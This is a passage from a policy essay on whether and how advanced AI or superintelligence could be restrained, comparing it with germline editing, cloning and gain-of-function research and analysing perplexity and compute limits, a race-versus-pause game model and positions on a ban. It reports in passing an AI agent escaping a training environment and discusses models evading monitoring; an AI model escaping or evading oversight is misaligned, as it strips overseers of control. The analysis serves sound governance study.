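The shift is incomplete for superintelligence. The legislators proposing bans argue almost entirely about desirability, and so do many of their opponents, who say that China would build it first or that the definitions are too broad. Specialists are divided, and many of those who oppose a ban do so because they think there is nothing yet to ban. Most legislators have not joined the debate. Miotti, who wants a ban, complained in June that most policymakers still weren't taking the danger seriously.

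The dispute about feasibility has also narrowed since Etzioni's survey. It is now largely about whether AI can keep building better AI without people, and the AI Security Institute says it doesn't know. The most direct test would be to let an AI system try, which Casar wants to forbid.

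## What do the four cases imply for advanced AI?

When Germany and Britain banned germline editing in 1990, nobody was making money from it. To stop the development of superintelligence today, a government would have to restrict some of the world's richest companies, which sell products at every stage of that development. This difference probably matters more than any similarity between AI and the four older technologies, though some of the similarities are useful.

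### How AI compares

Demand for AI is far higher than demand for anything in the four cases. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and large companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Few of those users have asked for superintelligence, and many might be content with what they have. Specialised systems could supply some of its medical and scientific benefits. But companies whose customers will leave for a better model, and armies whose rivals are building one, have no real substitute for building one themselves.

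Training a leading model is expensive and fairly easy to see. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-wrote the essay arguing that AI's future is already written) writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and that a few factories make virtually all the best ones. Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train such models, whereas He Jiankui edited embryos with a small team and cheap tools. Cost, visibility and the small number of capable actors therefore make AI look easier to restrain than germline editing. But a finished model is a computer file that can run on a few chips, so this advantage is lost once copies spread.

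AI also lacks an established regulator. The US government has delayed the release of some models, but developers don't need any American agency's approval to train a more capable one, whereas a trial of edited embryos would need approval from the FDA.

Gain-of-function research is the closest match for AI work already under way. In both fields the experiments came before most of the argument, accidents drew in politicians, and the people who best understood the danger had careers that depended on continuing the work. But the two fields are funded differently. The White House could stop much of the flu research in 2014 by withholding grants. Customers and investors pay for AI, so a government that wanted to restrict it would have to pass a law or stretch an existing one, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

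Disputes over what AI restrictions should cover look more like those over cloning. Research and reproductive cloning used the same technique, and the training that might lead to superintelligence also produces coding assistants. But superintelligence would be harder to recognise than a cloned child, which is partly why the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems that companies already use.

Of the four cases, geoengineering comes closest to one actor cheaply doing something that affects everybody. That describes copying and running a dangerous model much better than inventing one, which takes the budget of a very large company. Geoengineering also differs from AI in that a country would have to cool the planet visibly for decades, and only governments would pay for the result.

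None of these three offered much profit before the contested step. Germline editing offers more, because companies can sell gene therapies for patients, but they can go on curing patients indefinitely without editing embryos. AI has no such separation between profitable work and the contested step, because customers pay for models that write better software, and the same skill makes a model more useful for building its successor.

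### Users depend on today's models, investors on tomorrow's

AI already in use is becoming entrenched, much as IVF did, because people pay for it and would object to losing it. Barnett expects restraint to seem a greater sacrifice as economies, armies and daily life come to depend on AI.

Nobody depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist. A restriction that left current models running would affect their users little at first. Investors are more exposed, since they are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A ban on further progress could therefore ruin some investors before most users noticed any difference.

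The industry also has political influence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives lead lobbying efforts through Leading the Future, a political committee that favours policies friendly to AI companies. This lobbying resembles the resistance Parson expects from any mature industry.

Yet the leading companies have shown that they can slow down. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has put off its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Like the flu researchers' pause of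 2012, these delays are short and voluntary, so they are little evidence of whether the companies would accept a long one.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, used to argue that the world could hardly stop superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with Ilya Sutskever, said that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might need something like a global surveillance regime. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, gave reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

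OpenAI proposes that laboratories agree on limits and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the Asilomar scientists also expected to relax their rules, and those rules still restrained people until then. But Asilomar specified which experiments needed which precautions. Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

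In Herzog and Parson's terms, the plan mixes risk management with bargaining. It would allow time to learn how to monitor models, and it would stop cautious companies from falling behind reckless ones.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity follows from it:

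perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it gives them one in five, its perplexity is 5. A lower score is better, so laboratories would agree not to train a model whose score fell below a certain number.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published the losses of Anthropic's models, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

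Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a falling limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit might have missed most of the company's progress in that time, though pretraining has since started to improve quickly again.

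A developer could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to tokens that do occur, so its perplexity would be infinite and would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but Kaplan thinks developers could worsen their score in other ways with almost no effort or expense, without making the model weaker.

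Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A perplexity limit raises the scope dilemma again because, like Britain's embryo law of 1990, it would cover one technique and miss others. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, an approach closer to Canada's cloning law. But nobody can test a finished model before it is trained. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators liked the scale of pretraining as a measure because they could track the chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a training run would produce.

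Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry more about what they call overhang, in which laboratories could keep discovering better methods without using them, then make a sudden leap when the limit loosened or somebody broke it. They also think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They would therefore use the limit as a first standard and amend it. That seems right, provided companies don't treat meeting the limit as proof of safety.

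Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said on the same day that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the threshold at which a Californian law begins to apply. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has suggested 10²⁵ instead, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most rivals' models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on measuring computing power. Another user replied that "most" models need not include Anthropic's most powerful ones.

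Any of these measures would need an outside checker. In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which Kaplan wants companies to track. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers, but rivals in a shared agreement would probably want to see those same details.

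### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they one day wanted to, rather than whether they should. The answer assumes a particular plan, in which countries would forbid training runs above a set size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

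Fifteen developments could wreck such a plan, in four groups. The table sorts them by how easily Barnett thinks anyone could undo them.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | Monitoring that people can subvert | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Limits on training stop working | | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | More efficient methods; new approaches to AI |
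| Dangerous models exist | | | Somebody develops one, releases one, or releases one that runs by itself |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Public dependence on AI; changes in world politics | |

The political obstacles are mostly easier to undo than a discovery, which is permanent. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that politicians could control the technology if they had the will.

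More efficient methods show how quickly the option could shrink. Estimates of how far they cut the computing power needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The time they take to cut it tenfold is therefore:

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or ln 10 / ln 60 ≈ 0.56 years

If so, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only 10²⁵ between seven months and two years from now. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic suggests, would gain about that much time.

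Control would be harder once a dangerous model existed. Its owner could promise to delete it, but other countries could not verify that every copy was gone. Governments would then have to control the use of such models as well as their training, which would mean monitoring much smaller groups of chips. Heninger's point that copying is easier than inventing applies especially strongly here.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and so advises acting early. The obvious weakness of this argument is that it would justify acting early at any date. A system for monitoring chips would also give governments a lot of power over the industry, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. But for now Barnett asks only for preparations, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and opening talks with China. These roughly fit Collingridge's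 idea of corrigibility, because they cost relatively little and leave both choices open.

### When a country would pause for its own sake

Many opponents of a moratorium say that no country would stick to one, because whichever raced ahead would dominate the others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested that claim with a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026).

Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the superintelligence, a risk that pausing avoids. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, so when W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either country loses control, both lose C.

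Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a country gains by racing, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, a country does better to pause too when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

If the rival races, it does better to pause only when:

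C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Take two evenly matched countries, so that q = 0.5, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which makes B = 1.5. The first threshold is then about 1.59 and the second about 8.86. Below 1.59 both countries race, and above 8.86 both pause whatever the other does. In between, each will do what it expects the other to do. With C = 5, for example, one country's expected payoffs are:

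| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This country races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Both would much prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. A treaty could get both to pause, but probably only if it included reliable inspections.

A large lead makes this harder. If one country has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause once C reaches 1.35, even if its rival races. But the country behind will race even if the leader pauses, unless C is at least 3.56, because racing is its best hope of catching up. This counts against the view that the United States should get far ahead first so that it can slow down later.

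The model's weakest assumption is its definition of a pause. When both countries pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence safely and wins the prize. That is careful development, which is not what most campaigners mean by a moratorium. Suppose instead that nobody built it during a pause, and that each country valued that situation at 0.5, halfway between losing and winning. Suppose also that a country that broke the pause would certainly win, since it would have no competitor. Each country would then keep to the pause only if 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C ≥ 2.33. If it thought the pause no better than losing, C would have to be at least 5.67. A real moratorium can still be in a country's interest, but only if the country is more fearful than the original model requires.

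The results also depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. With a 5% risk, the first threshold rises from 1.59 to 2.93. The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a company may gain from a race that harms its country, and it includes only two countries and one decision.

The paper cites open letters, polls, the AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that governments' estimate of C is rising. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than the list suggests. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition. Their model shows that racing isn't always the rational choice, but it can't establish which side of the thresholds the United States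 and China are on.

### Do the comparisons mislead?

A critic could say that people pick whichever precedent supports the conclusion they already hold. Supporters of a ban cite human cloning, while opponents cite failed attempts to hold back useful machines.

Nuclear weapons are probably the most common comparison, but they make international control of AI look too easy in some ways and too hard in others. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. An AI treaty would be harder to verify because inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they counted missiles. The chips that train AI also have ordinary commercial uses, which nuclear weapons don't. On the other hand, an AI that escaped control would threaten its maker as much as its maker's enemies, which gives rivals a better reason to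 cooperate than they had over most weapons.

The four cases may also be a poor guide to timing. AI already helps build better AI, whereas cloned sheep don't help with cloning. If AI continues to speed its own development, the time between a demonstration and entrenchment could be much shorter than the years it took in any of the older controversies.

These objections most weaken arguments from frequency, such as "societies have usually managed to hold back". They weaken explanations of how a restraint failed less, because we can check whether the same causes are present. For instance, a limit on perplexity has a clear counterpart to the gap in Britain's embryo law.

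### What follows for each position

People who want superintelligence prohibited can cite germline editing and mirror life, where bans or strong norms arrived before anyone had a product to defend. On that precedent, waiting for a demonstration would be a mistake. But they have to explain how to define what is banned without including ordinary software, and how to overcome companies and investors of a kind that supporters of the 1990 laws never faced.

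The best precedent for a conditional pause is recombinant DNA, where scientists could work on safety without doing the experiments they feared. It is disputed whether AI allows this, since some safety researchers need to study very capable models. After the 2015 gene-editing summit, nobody could say whether the condition for going ahead had been met, and in the case of whaling, the majority kept the moratorium regardless. Supporters of an AI pause would do well to specify in advance the test for lifting it and who will judge whether it has been met, which the OpenAI proposal has not done.

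Those who prefer ordinary regulation would let development continue under rules on testing, disclosure and incidents. In support of this approach, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so the question is "how" as well as "whether". Critics of the gene-editing academies complained about the same change of question. Regulation has worked tolerably well for cars and pollution, where governments could correct their mistakes after seeing the harm, but it is a weaker answer to a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

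The case for no special restraint rests partly on past excesses of caution, such as the overestimated dangers at Asilomar and the deaths linked to Germany's nuclear closures. If AI finds treatments sooner, delaying it will also lead to deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the victims. Supporters of this view add that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", in the words of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues. That is a good objection to a pause by one country. Supporters would need more to argue against a joint pause with inspections. They would have to show that China would cheat undetected, or that losing control of a superintelligence would not be much worse than losing the race.
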